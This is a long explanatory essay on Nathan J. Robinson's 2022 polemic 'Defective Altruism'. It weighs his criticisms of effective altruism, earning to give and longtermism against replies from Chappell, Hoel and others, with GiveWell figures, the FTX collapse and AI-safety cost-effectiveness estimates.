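# Nathan J. Robinson's "Defective Altruism" and his case against longtermism and AI-risk priorities

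## What is "Defective Altruism", and what was it written against?

*Defective Altruism* is a long polemical essay by Nathan J. Robinson, published in September 2022 in *Current Affairs*, the left-wing American magazine he edits. It criticizes effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Robinson thinks the movement rests on bad moral philosophy and has little interest in politics. He also objects to its turn toward the far future. Many of its leading figures had come to believe that preventing human extinction, particularly extinction caused by intelligent machines, matters more than solving most present problems. Robinson proposes socialism instead as the way to do good.

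Robinson, an English-born American writer, founded *Current Affairs* with Oren Nimni in 2015. Subscriptions and donations fund the magazine. He is a libertarian socialist who opposes both authoritarian state socialism and free-market capitalism, and he names Noam Chomsky as his main political influence. He made the general case for his politics in *Why You Should Be a Socialist* (2019). Much of his magazine writing is long rebuttals of public figures, including Jordan Peterson, Ben Shapiro and Brett Kavanaugh, whose Senate testimony he answered in about 10,000 words. *Defective Altruism* is a similar rebuttal of the effective altruism movement.

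### Effective altruism and its vocabulary

The movement took shape in the 2000s and got its name in 2011, according to Wikipedia's article *Effective altruism*, which lists the philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill among its main influences. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), the founders first objected to the lack of evidence behind much charitable giving. Robinson first heard a similar pitch around 2013. The argument was that people have a duty to relieve suffering but can easily feel they are doing good while achieving very little, because many charities report what they spend and never carefully measure the results.

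Two organisations come up throughout his essay. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, tries to work out which charities save lives. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit, gives career advice in the same spirit and ranks the world's problems by how much good one more person could do by working on each.

Robinson traces the wish to do the *most* good to utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. He acknowledges in a note that effective altruists often deny being strict utilitarians, but he treats the theory as the movement's foundation.

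Its best-known early advice was "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. The argument depends on replaceability, the idea that the good or harm you do in a job counts only to the extent that it differs from what the next person hired would have done. Suppose a law student must choose between becoming a public defender and joining a large corporate firm. If she turns down the defender's job, somebody else will take it and the clients will still get a lawyer. Somebody else would take the corporate job too, but probably wouldn't give most of the salary to an anti-malaria charity, so by this reasoning she does more good at the firm. Robinson heard a graduate student make this argument to a real law student, who became angry.

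The same reasoning applies to harm. Robinson quotes a philosophy paper in which MacAskill considers someone taking a job at a petrochemical company that adds to global warming. For MacAskill, the company's emissions count against taking the job only if this employee's work would lead to more carbon dioxide than a replacement's would.

Effective altruists also choose causes by a related idea, neglectedness, which means how few resources a problem already receives. They use it to judge what an extra person or dollar can achieve. If thousands of capable people already work on a problem, they have presumably taken the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours applied this reasoning to climate change. It estimated that the world spends more than $640 billion a year on the problem and concluded that a newcomer would probably do more good elsewhere.

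Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill usually argues for it in three steps: future people matter, there could be a great many of them, and we can affect how their lives go. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions we face today. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves concluded from it that, when we evaluate actions, we can often begin by ignoring all their effects in the first hundred or even thousand years.

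Longtermists give special weight to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002, as Émile P. Torres recounts in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), an earlier *Current Affairs* article that Robinson draws on heavily. A war or famine that kills many millions is not existential in this sense if humanity could recover from it.

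### The moment of publication

In late summer 2022 the movement was getting more attention than ever. MacAskill had just published *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism for general readers, and had discussed it with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. Lewis-Kraus's *Do Better* (2022), a long profile of MacAskill, had run in the *New Yorker*'s August 15 issue.

There was also a great deal of money. Robinson reports that donors had apparently committed $46 billion to EA causes, though he adds that most of this seemed to be pledges from the same few billionaires. The best-known of the donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose fortune Robinson puts at $22.5 billion. Bankman-Fried was earning to give on an enormous scale. MacAskill had recommended that path to him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT, as the philosopher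 Crary (2023) recounts. (FTX went bankrupt two months after the essay came out, and Robinson added a bracketed update on its collapse.)

What seems to have struck Robinson most was where the movement now wanted people to work. He goes through the 80,000 Hours list of highest priorities, which ran in this order:

1. artificial intelligence
2. research into what the priorities should be
3. building effective altruism
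4. pandemics

80,000 Hours then named some issues that it had examined less but thought might be as pressing, including conflict between great powers, global governance and the governance of space. It suggested that a minority of people should explore these. It put nuclear security, better decision-making in institutions and the extreme risks of climate change in a lower group, where it guessed that one more person would achieve somewhat less.

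### The argument in order

Robinson begins with the movement's name, which he finds self-righteous because it implies that everybody else is ineffective or selfish. He notes that an early placeholder, apparently a joke, was "Super Hardcore Do-Gooders". He says he was sympathetic to the movement at first, but became less so when he saw how determined effective altruists were to quantify moral decisions and maximise the good. His first example is earning to give. He tells the story of the law student, cites an early talk in which MacAskill recommended banking as an ethical career, and mentions Bankman-Fried.

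Robinson then criticises utilitarianism, which he thinks always leads to horrifying conclusions unless people temper it with moral limits from outside the theory. He borrows a dilemma from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in which effective altruists must either give up maximising, which leaves them with platitudes such as "we should help others", or keep it and accept conclusions that no sane person could.

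Robinson cites MacAskill's argument that sweatshops are good for poor countries, and an EA lecture that proposed "mission hedging", in which a climate foundation buys shares in fossil-fuel companies so that it has the most money to spend when emissions are worst. He also says that MacAskill's argument about the petrochemical job contains the outline of a case for becoming a concentration camp guard, though MacAskill himself calls such guards reprehensible. Robinson suspects that the movement's spokesmen have since played down this side of their thinking because it looked bad. MacAskill has conceded that emphasizing "earning to give" so heavily may have been a mistake.

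Robinson then turns to politics, looking at the practical advice in Singer's *The Life You Can Save* and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. Most of it is to give money, change one's career or shopping habits, and persuade friends to do the same, though Singer also suggests writing to politicians about foreign aid. Robinson complains that neither Singer nor MacAskill thinks much about mass movements. He argues that if the aim is to move money from Wall Street to people who need it, a tax would work far better than sending idealists there to earn it and give it away.

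Robinson considers a reply from the philosopher Brian Berkey, who argues that if systemic change (change to laws, institutions or the economic order) does more good than charity, critics who say so are already arguing on effective altruism's own terms, and their criticism belongs to a debate within the movement. Robinson grants that the criticism is compatible with effective altruism's premises, but says he is criticising the movement that actually exists, with its particular intellectuals and organisations.

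Robinson also thinks longtermism's defenders publicly present it as a truism about caring for future people, which socialists have always done, and play down its stranger parts. Those include a moral case for settling space and, in Bostrom's version, for running vast numbers of digital simulations of human beings. Robinson objects that a consistent longtermist could ignore present problems, including climate change, except where they affect humanity's distant prospects.

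Robinson then goes through the 80,000 Hours list item by item, leaving AI aside at first. He finds research into priorities absurd because he thinks the priorities are obvious: war, climate disaster, fascism, and decent housing and health care for everybody. He calls building effective altruism a "moral pyramid scheme", in which people do good by recruiting others who will do good by recruiting others. He accepts pandemics as a real priority but dislikes justifying it by the risk of extinction, because that concern leaves little room for asking whether poor people get the same care as rich people.

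On AI, the top item, Robinson complains that nobody has shown how anyone could build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and that worrying about one distracts from the harms computers will really cause. He cites Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, who agrees. Her criticism leads him to charge that the movement is also undemocratic and at times racist, because its proponents show little interest in what people other than Oxford philosophers think the world's priorities should be.

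Robinson tells readers who would at least credit effective altruists with sincerity that good intentions count for very little if the results are bad. He concludes that the world does not need the movement at all: "There's already a form of effective altruism, and it's called socialism." He says doing good takes patient, unglamorous work with other people, and he tells idealists to leave EA and help build the global Left. In a final note, with his tongue "only partly" in his cheek, he recommends donating to *Current Affairs*.

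Robinson agrees with effective altruists on more than this tone suggests. His answer about intentions is itself an appeal to consequences, and he writes that a person could technically be a socialist effective altruist, somebody who has concluded, as he has, that replacing capitalist institutions is the best way to help people flourish. He supports animal rights, as many effective altruists do. He thought GiveWell's original project made plenty of sense, and he gives 80,000 Hours great credit for warning about pandemics long before COVID-19. He asks what the movement adds to beliefs he already held, and most of the essay is his hostile answer.

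### Earlier articles in the magazine

In an early reaction, a reader posted the essay on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, under the title *Defective Altruism article in Current Affairs Magazine*. The reader called it "pretty hack-y", though with a couple of more substantive points, and complained that it used the usual out-of-context quotations from Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom. Some of those quotations were familiar because *Current Affairs* had already printed them in Torres's article of July 2021.

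Torres, an intellectual historian, starts from a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself without limit. Tallinn had helped to set up a research centre on existential risk where Torres was once a visiting scholar. Torres traces Tallinn's attitude to Bostrom's calculation that about 10<sup>23</sup> biological humans could exist if humanity colonised the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs. Torres says a longtermist who could either lift one billion living people out of extreme poverty or benefit 0.00000000001 percent of those possible future people should choose the second option. That percentage is one in ten trillion, or 10 billion people, which is ten times as many as the first option would help.

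The article concludes that longtermism gives wealthy people a moral excuse to neglect poverty and any warming short of runaway warming. Robinson takes from it both this conclusion and Bostrom's remark that priorities one to four should all be reducing existential risk. Torres thinks we should care equally about people whenever they live, and rejects only the cosmic ambitions. Robinson, however, is willing in a note to question equal concern itself. He thinks people have particular duties to their neighbours and to restrain their own country, and that the next generation can worry about the long term. He discussed the subject again with Torres in a May 2023 interview, which the magazine headlined *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*.

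Robinson points readers to two older pieces on AI. In *The Singularity Prophets*, the computer scientist Benjamin Charles Germain Lee (2020) contrasted predictions of runaway machine intelligence with what machine learning was already doing to people. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, for instance, were labelling training data for a median wage of $2.75 an hour. Lee compared the case for worrying about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny probability demands action because the possible loss is so great. He also suspected that such talk suited technology executives, because it cast the machine as the enemy just as the public was beginning to hold executives responsible. Robinson's essay makes similar complaints about small probabilities and distraction.

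The other piece, by the artificial intelligence engineer Ryan Metz, was about forgery. Metz warned that software would soon produce perfectly realistic images of anyone doing anything, and that fake police footage and fake confessions would soon follow. Robinson quoted this warning approvingly five years later in *How To Keep The Truth Alive*. Robinson had himself written about the American military's work on autonomous drone swarms. In *Defective Altruism*, he counts those swarms and Metz's forgeries among the dangers of computing that he does take seriously.

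## Is effective altruism a poor substitute for politics, and what did FTX show?

Robinson tells the story of the law student without working out what the graduate student's advice would achieve. GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) estimates that the malaria charities it recommends save a life for about $5,500 with bed nets and $4,000 with preventive medicine. If the corporate firm paid her enough to give away $50,000 a year, her money would save about nine people a year through nets or twelve through medicine. Over a thirty-year career at the same prices, nets would save about 270. If the replaceability argument is right, the clients she would have defended lose only the difference between her work and the next applicant's. The advice is therefore sound unless that difference is worth more than nine lives a year.

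The true figure is probably lower. GiveWell's costs per life saved are averages for grants it made from 2022 to 2024, and each further dollar tends to save fewer lives. In GiveWell's illustration, the first $1 million of nets goes where malaria is worst and saves 200 people at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 people at $8,000 each. At $8,000 each, the lawyer saves about six people a year, which is still a lot for one person.

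### What Robinson's objections change

His first objection is that the job may do harm. The simple version of replaceability assumes that whoever takes the job does it equally well. A commenter on the EA Forum who thought the graduate student was basically right conceded that this assumption needs adjusting, since she might be better than the person she displaces. If she wins a case for a polluter that a mediocre lawyer would have lost, she has done harm that the simple version leaves out. Her absence would also hurt the public defender's clients more than the simple version implies.

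Those corrections only change the total, but Robinson's deeper objection is that some work is wrong even if someone else would do it, and saving lives elsewhere doesn't make up for it. MacAskill agrees that this is true of concentration camp guards, but Robinson complains that he never explains where to draw the line between that and a petrochemical job. In his May 2023 interview with Torres for Current Affairs, Robinson added that a decent guard might keep a sadist out of the post, so the replaceability argument seems to favour applying for the job. Robinson is right that the line is vague, but most corporate law is well on the acceptable side of it.

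The commenter replied that Robinson accepts some harm himself, since printing and mailing thousands of copies of *Current Affairs* uses resources and adds to climate change, and he presumably thinks the benefits are worth it. The commenter then asked readers to imagine telling ten thousand parents that their children will get no malaria pills because stock trading violates the categorical imperative. The argument for the trader is strong even though the pills would save far fewer than ten thousand lives. By GiveWell's figures, treating ten thousand children at $7 each costs $70,000 and saves about 17 lives, because most of the children would have survived anyway.

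Robinson also doubts that people on Wall Street will keep donating, though he doesn't estimate how many will stop. If one in ten of the remaining donors stopped after each year, the average donor would give for fewer than ten years out of thirty, and the lawyer's expected total would fall from 270 lives to just under 90.

That leaves taxation, his preferred way to move the money. A tax reaches every rich lawyer, including those who would never donate. But the student can only campaign for a tax, not impose one. Suppose the tax would send $1 billion a year to malaria control. Her campaigning would match a year's donation if it raised the chance of one year of that revenue by one in 20,000. That isn't an absurd hope for a good organiser, and if the tax lasted, an even smaller increase would be enough. So the arithmetic Robinson dislikes can favour political campaigning over donating.

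It does so only if the state spends the money on the world's poorest people. Singer suggests that readers lobby for that. Robinson mocks this as Singer's idea of doing politics, but it addresses the weak point in Robinson's own proposal. Governments can also stop giving. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* describes the stop-work orders and frozen payments that followed foreign aid cuts in early 2025. GiveWell approved 25 grants, worth $53 million, to meet urgent needs that the cuts created. That is small beside a rich country's aid budget, which supports Robinson's view that government decisions matter more than gifts.

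### Hoel's dilemma and Chappell's answer

Robinson's philosophical case rests on a dilemma he borrows from Erik Hoel. Hoel (2022), in *Why I am not an effective altruist*, begins with a runaway trolley. Most people would divert it to kill one person instead of five, but hardly anyone approves of a surgeon who murders a healthy passer-by and uses the organs to save five patients, though the count of deaths is the same. Hoel calls utilitarianism's approval of such acts its "poison", which effective altruists must either accept or dilute with rules from outside the theory, such as a ban on causing harm. Adding these rules resembles the way ancient astronomers added circles to save an earth-centred model of the planets, and Hoel argues that enough dilution leaves only platitudes.

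Hoel thinks the sums can't work because some goods and evils aren't comparable. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that if a hiccup is bad at all, some enormous number of hiccups must be worse than sharks tearing one person apart. Hoel denies that any number of hiccups could be worse. He may well be right, but his objection damages effective altruism less than Robinson needs it to. Someone choosing between two malaria programmes is comparing children's deaths with children's deaths. The objection applies to GiveWell only where GiveWell converts unlike benefits, such as longer lives and higher incomes, into a single score.

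Hoel also draws a different practical conclusion. He says effective altruists add a lot of good to the world, agrees with them about AI safety and animal suffering, and advises them to keep diluting their utilitarianism. Robinson acknowledges that Hoel likes most of what effective altruists do, but says he himself doesn't.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell accepts the diluted version and denies that it is empty. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) defends "beneficentrism", the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among a person's central life projects. Someone can believe this and still refuse to murder one person to save five, and still keep most of her money for other things. On earning to give, Chappell claims only that among already permissible careers, people have good moral reason to prefer a better-paid one if they would donate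 the extra. He says he would call the movement's core principles truisms if people didn't neglect them so widely.

One of his examples shows that they aren't platitudes. In 2016 the head of Oxfam GB told a magazine that his charity shouldn't work only where schooling is cheap, because that would abandon children in places such as South Sudan. Chappell asks us to suppose that the money that educates 100 children there could educate 1,000 in Bangladesh. Choosing South Sudan would then leave 900 more children without schooling. A principle that the head of a large charity rejects has some content, so Hoel's second option is better than he and Robinson allow. Its drawback is that once moral limits come from outside the arithmetic, the law student can't use the arithmetic to work out which jobs are permissible, and Chappell leaves that question to other moral theories.

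He also argues that the critics do harm, since anyone who talks one person out of giving $50,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities is causally responsible for about ten deaths a year. Robinson could reject this way of assigning responsibility, but he insists on judging the movement by its results, and he urges idealists to leave it without considering the deaths that lost donations might cause.

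### Systemic change

Robinson argues in *Defective Altruism* that effective altruists think little about mass action, noting that their leading manifestos never mention Fight for 15 or Justice for Janitors, two American campaigns by low-paid workers. In the 2023 interview, he said this was because people who join a mass movement can't measure their own contribution, so joining one hardly fits effective altruism's method. Torres added that effective altruists seldom discuss how colonialism made poor countries poor.

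Berkey's answer that this is a dispute within the movement is a sound defence of its principles. Chappell argues that if the critics' evidence suggests working for systemic change is the better bet, effective altruists should do it, and if it doesn't, the critics have no grounds for preferring it. He also observes that the movement's donors already fund work to prevent human extinction, though the value of that work is very hard to quantify. The philosopher Alexander Dietz thinks the real complaint is that effective altruists neglect obligations people have collectively. Berkey disputes that reading in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2019).

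Robinson's rejoinder is about the effective altruism movement as it exists, and Chappell inadvertently supports some of his case. Chappell writes that he doesn't "even know where to begin" with somebody who thinks abolishing capitalism is the best way to improve the world, and he leaves such disagreements aside. If other effective altruists feel the same way, they won't listen much to a socialist who joins their internal debate.

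But Robinson needs evidence too. He told Torres, "I am a socialist because I am a lowercase effective altruist," which commits him to a factual claim about which kind of work helps people more. The essay contains almost no evidence for that claim. He gives two reasons for being a socialist, neither of them about results: that the socialist movement doesn't rest on repugnant arguments, and that it includes everybody, especially people whom capitalism has harmed.

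He could have used the record of the campaigns he names. California and New York both passed laws in 2016 to phase in a $15 minimum wage, after years of strikes by Fight for 15 workers. Someone would still have to estimate how much the strikes contributed and how much one more organiser would add. Chappell accepts this sort of historical evidence and suggests that the record of civil rights activism could support a case for similar activism today.

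The EA Forum commenter agreed with Robinson that it is deeply unjust for a random American lawyer's choices to decide who dies of malaria, but said that working only for systemic change leaves many people without treatment they need now. Singer had made a similar point in a reply to earlier critics in the *Boston Review*. He wrote that where treating the symptoms of poverty is the best anyone can do, it still saves lives and preserves sight, which is "not bad for Band-Aids".

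### Who sets the priorities

Robinson also calls the movement undemocratic. He told Torres that people who think they have found the mathematically correct goals have no reason to care what anybody else thinks. He said the movement believes "elites based out of a castle in Oxford should rule the world". The castle is a country estate near Oxford that, according to Torres, effective altruists bought for £15 million. In response to the suggestion that the movement prefers technocracy, Singer pointed out that Jeremy Bentham and his utilitarian followers led the campaign for democratic reform in Britain.

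The inference is weak in any case, because socialists also think they are right, and a person can be certain about a policy and still put it to a vote. Robinson also claims that effective altruists don't believe Africans can decide what is best for Africa, but GiveWell listed GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor people cash to spend as they choose, among its top charities for about a decade. His criticism about power is stronger, since donors decide where the money goes and the people it is meant to help have no vote.

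Some members of the EA Forum took part of this seriously. The reader who posted the essay there called it a polemic but asked for statistics on the "white male" criticism. This reader reported that half the participants in one AI safety course group, and a fifth in another, were not white. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of effective altruists were white and 68.8% were male. The forum reader also found the movement's low ranking of climate change understandable but thought it looked bad. People in India or South America, for example, are unlikely to join a movement that tells them the floods and crop failures around them matter relatively little.

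Other responses were less accommodating. One forum user saw only familiar complaints about utilitarianism and misunderstandings of economics in Robinson's article. A philosophy student who writes as "Bentham's Bulldog" also published a reply.

### FTX

When Robinson first published his essay, he described FTX as "a business helping people commit fraud". This was a jibe at cryptocurrency, and he offered no evidence about FTX's accounts. Two months later, customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX couldn't pay them. It had secretly passed their deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

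In a brief update in November 2022, Robinson reported that Bankman-Fried had lost 94% of his net worth in a day, advised readers to stay away from cryptocurrency, and said the collapse might be a major blow to the movement's funding. In the 2023 interview, Torres, not Robinson, brought up FTX, mainly to say how much money had been lost. Robinson did not present the fraud as proof of his philosophical case in either place.

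MacAskill was much closer to the disaster. According to *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, he was among the prominent effective altruists who staffed the FTX Future Fund. He and his colleagues resigned from it as the company failed. He wrote on Twitter that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had betrayed MacAskill and everyone else and abandoned the movement's principles. MacAskill pointed to passages in his own book and in Ord's that warn against doing harm for a greater good.

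The case against depending on one donor is clear. Charities lost grants that Bankman-Fried had promised them, and his reputation for generosity had helped him attract investors. The *New Yorker*'s *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* fairly argues that the movement's leaders couldn't have known that FTX would collapse, but had every incentive to ignore warnings. The leaders of any cause with one enormous donor have that incentive, whatever their philosophy.

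The fraud's implications for the philosophy are less clear. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) blames "profound philosophical errors", and earning to give could plausibly lead to recklessness. A second billion dollars adds little to a rich person's comfort, but it buys almost as many malaria nets as the first. A donor therefore has reason to take gambles that a selfish person would refuse.

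Bankman-Fried took this reasoning very far. In a March 2022 podcast, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. He said, with a caveat, that he would play, and he was willing to keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2% (0.51 × 2 = 1.02), but after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about one in 840.

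The movement's philosophers already knew about this kind of problem. Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Foundation, had co-written a 2021 paper on it, and Hoel quotes its conclusion that every way of ranking such bets is deeply unpalatable. Knowing about the problem does not mean endorsing recklessness, and many people commit fraud without a philosophical reason. What Bankman-Fried did was also wrong by effective altruism's own calculations, given the losses to customers and charities.

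Still, MacAskill's defence rests on the moral limits that Hoel calls dilution, so those limits have to hold even when billions of dollars seem to be at stake. The episode doesn't undermine Chappell's beneficentrism, which leaves room for a firm rule against stealing, but it makes teaching ambitious young people to treat such rules as negotiable look worse. One case can't settle how far, if at all, Bankman-Fried acted on his stated beliefs.

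### Money and AI companies in 2026

Robinson's guess about funding was wrong for GiveWell, at least over the longer run. GiveWell raised $616 million in the year to January 2026, a record and 49% more than the year before. Individual donors and family foundations gave 84% of it. Another $100 million came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which promised a larger sum for the following year in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). GiveWell expects the programmes it funded in 2025 to save about 86,000 lives, and thinks its 2026 grants may approach or exceed $1 billion.

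Much larger sums may come from AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began selling shares to the public on November 19, 2026. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* values the company's pledge at $48 billion, slightly more than the $46 billion Robinson reported for the whole movement in 2022. But the shares are to go to a public benefit fund, which need not support effective altruist causes.

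Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, points out that the sale also enriched many employees who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. People also move between the movement and Anthropic. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving the foundation after almost seven years to help design Claude's character.

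Left-wing critics of effective altruism are alarmed. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects it to bring the movement billions. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis complains that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists, which recalls Robinson's joke about a moral pyramid scheme. Manifund, a fundraising body within the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research, who was convicted of fraud over the FTX collapse.

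The Trump administration attacks the movement for nearly the opposite reason. Nolan and Forlini report that officials associate it with warnings of human extinction that could lead to regulation and slow American AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has grown too close to those companies to restrain them. His worry resembles the one about FTX, without any suggestion of fraud. An effective altruist who expects Anthropic shares to fund decades of good works has a reason to want the company to keep growing, even if she believes its technology could be catastrophic.

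## Does longtermism sacrifice people alive today?

In *Defective Altruism*, Robinson accepts ordinary concern for future generations but objects to the longtermist claims that more people with good lives make the world better, that humanity should therefore settle space, and that preventing extinction comes before relieving present suffering. He thinks a species that acted on these beliefs would become "a kind of cancer on the universe", and he would let the manatees have the planet if humans died out.

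### The calculation

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare the good that $100 can do in roughly the next century with the good it can do after that. Their near-term benchmark is malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For the far future, they multiply the expected number of future people by how much $100 reduces the chance that those people never exist.

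The expected number of future people is an average weighted by probability, so the biggest scenario accounts for most of it. If humans stay on Earth for another million years, with ten billion people in each century, 10<sup>14</sup> people will live. If they fill the Milky Way, the number is 10<sup>36</sup>, and a one in ten thousand chance of that adds 10<sup>32</sup> to the average. Greaves and MacAskill use 10<sup>24</sup> as their main estimate and consider it cautious. They also try 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>, and for the smallest figure they give no weight to space settlement or conscious computers.

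For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, and they guess that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That would lower the risk by one in 100,000. Each $100 would then lower it by one in a trillion, which saves 100 lives in expectation if 10<sup>14</sup> people are yet to live. They make similar estimates for finding the remaining large asteroids and for strengthening health systems against pandemics.

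| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10<sup>24</sup> future people | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Robinson's ridicule of space settlement therefore undercuts much of the case for longtermism, but not all of it. If the estimates exclude space settlement and digital minds, bed nets beat asteroid detection easily and pandemic preparedness narrowly, but AI safety still beats bed nets by a factor of 4,000.

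The AI figures also have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill could base their asteroid estimate on the cost and results of NASA's survey, but they admit there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI, where they rely on expert surveys and their own judgement. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, AI safety spending would save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets would. They think it would be unreasonable to believe those percentages, but they list their cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest points of the argument.

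The result also depends on counting future welfare as much as present welfare. With a discount of 1% a year, everything after the first century, however long the future lasts, is worth only a little more than half as much as that century. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount would defeat their argument. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, and Robinson doesn't propose it.

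### What living people lose

Greaves and MacAskill don't propose harming anybody. They consider only far-future benefits that people can obtain without net harm in the near future, and they deny that the long-term good justifies atrocities. But living people would lose help they might otherwise have received. At $4,000 a life, $1 billion spent on nets would save 250,000 people, if the price held at that scale. By the paper's figures, the same money spent on AI has a 99.999% chance of preventing no catastrophe. Robinson is right that this is a real loss to actual people.

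Greaves and MacAskill call this worry "fanaticism". They imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. They call this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They also reply that a one-in-100,000 chance isn't absurdly small, since cyclists sensibly wear helmets against one-in-a-million risks. This reply is stronger for a government with $1 billion to spend than for a donor with $10,000, whose chance of averting a catastrophe is about one in ten billion.

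Karri Heikkinen raises a different objection, arguing that strong longtermism is hard to defend if small benefits to many people don't add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. A person saved from dying of malaria gains a great deal, while each future person gains only a tiny improvement in their odds. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, a voter, and someone cutting their carbon emissions also give any one person almost no benefit.

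I don't think Robinson can comfortably use Heikkinen's objection, because he wants people to join movements in which each person adds a "small drop to the bucket".

### The quotations

The sentence Robinson quotes about ignoring the first 100 or even 1,000 years comes from the introduction to Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft, and he quotes it accurately. The main text of the June 2021 revision, published more than a year before his essay, no longer contains it. The revision also applies the thesis to "the most important decision situations" instead of "a wide class" of them. But quoting the old version doesn't misrepresent the view, because the 2021 paper still recommends looking first only at far-future effects in those situations.

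He also treats Bostrom fairly. Bostrom (2003) gave existential risk the top four places only "for standard utilitarians", and Robinson keeps that condition. He leaves out what Bostrom says about people with a view closer to his own. If we care only about people who exist or will exist anyway, sudden extinction is bad because it would cut perhaps 40 years from each living person's life. Bostrom puts that in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and concludes that extinction risk would be very important without dominating everything else. (He adds that the stakes rise again if some people alive now might survive to enjoy a future in space.)

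Robinson's quotation of the remark about rich countries leaves out more context. Following Torres, he says a prominent effective altruist argued that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. In his dissertation, Beckstead (2013) says that this "now seems more plausible to me", because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so a life saved there may have larger effects on later generations. He explicitly sets aside justice and special obligations. In practice, other things are also far from equal, because saving a life costs much more in a rich country.

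Even in context, the remark ranks people's lives by their economic usefulness. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, cites it as part of a racist strain in longtermist thought. The remark is also weak on Beckstead's own terms, because a page earlier he writes that nobody knows how far, or how positively, the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach into the future.

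### Is it good to create more people?

Robinson wrongly describes the repugnant conclusion as the idea that maximising the number of people matters more than making their lives very good. The conclusion follows from adding up well-being, so the number of people matters only through its effect on the total. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, for a total of one trillion. On this view, a world of two trillion people at a welfare of 1 is better because its total is larger, although their lives are barely worth living. A world of half a trillion people at that level would be worse because its total is smaller. Robinson's next clause, about a colossal population with poor lives beating a small one in bliss, describes the conclusion roughly correctly.

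Someone can reject the repugnant conclusion and still accept longtermism. Beckstead describes critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If the amount is 10, each person at a welfare of 1 makes the world worse by 9, so the theory ranks the crowded world lower. But each future person at a welfare of 100 adds 90, and extinction would still be an enormous loss.

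Robinson needs to deny that adding happy people makes the world better, and in his notes he comes close. He cares more about existing people having good lives than about humanity lasting forever, and he cites the common intuition that we must help existing people but needn't create new ones. He also calls ours the "pivotal generation", with particular responsibilities for urgent problems. Longtermists make a similar claim about our place in history, but they count the risk of human extinction among those problems.

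MacAskill rejects neutrality about creating people because he thinks it leads to a paradox. In one possible world, A, Ann is never born. World B has the same people as A, with the same welfare, plus Ann with a welfare of 40. World C is the same as B except that Ann's welfare is 70. If adding a happy person makes no difference to value, B and C are each exactly as good as A, so they must be equally good. But C is better for Ann and worse for nobody, so it should be better than B.

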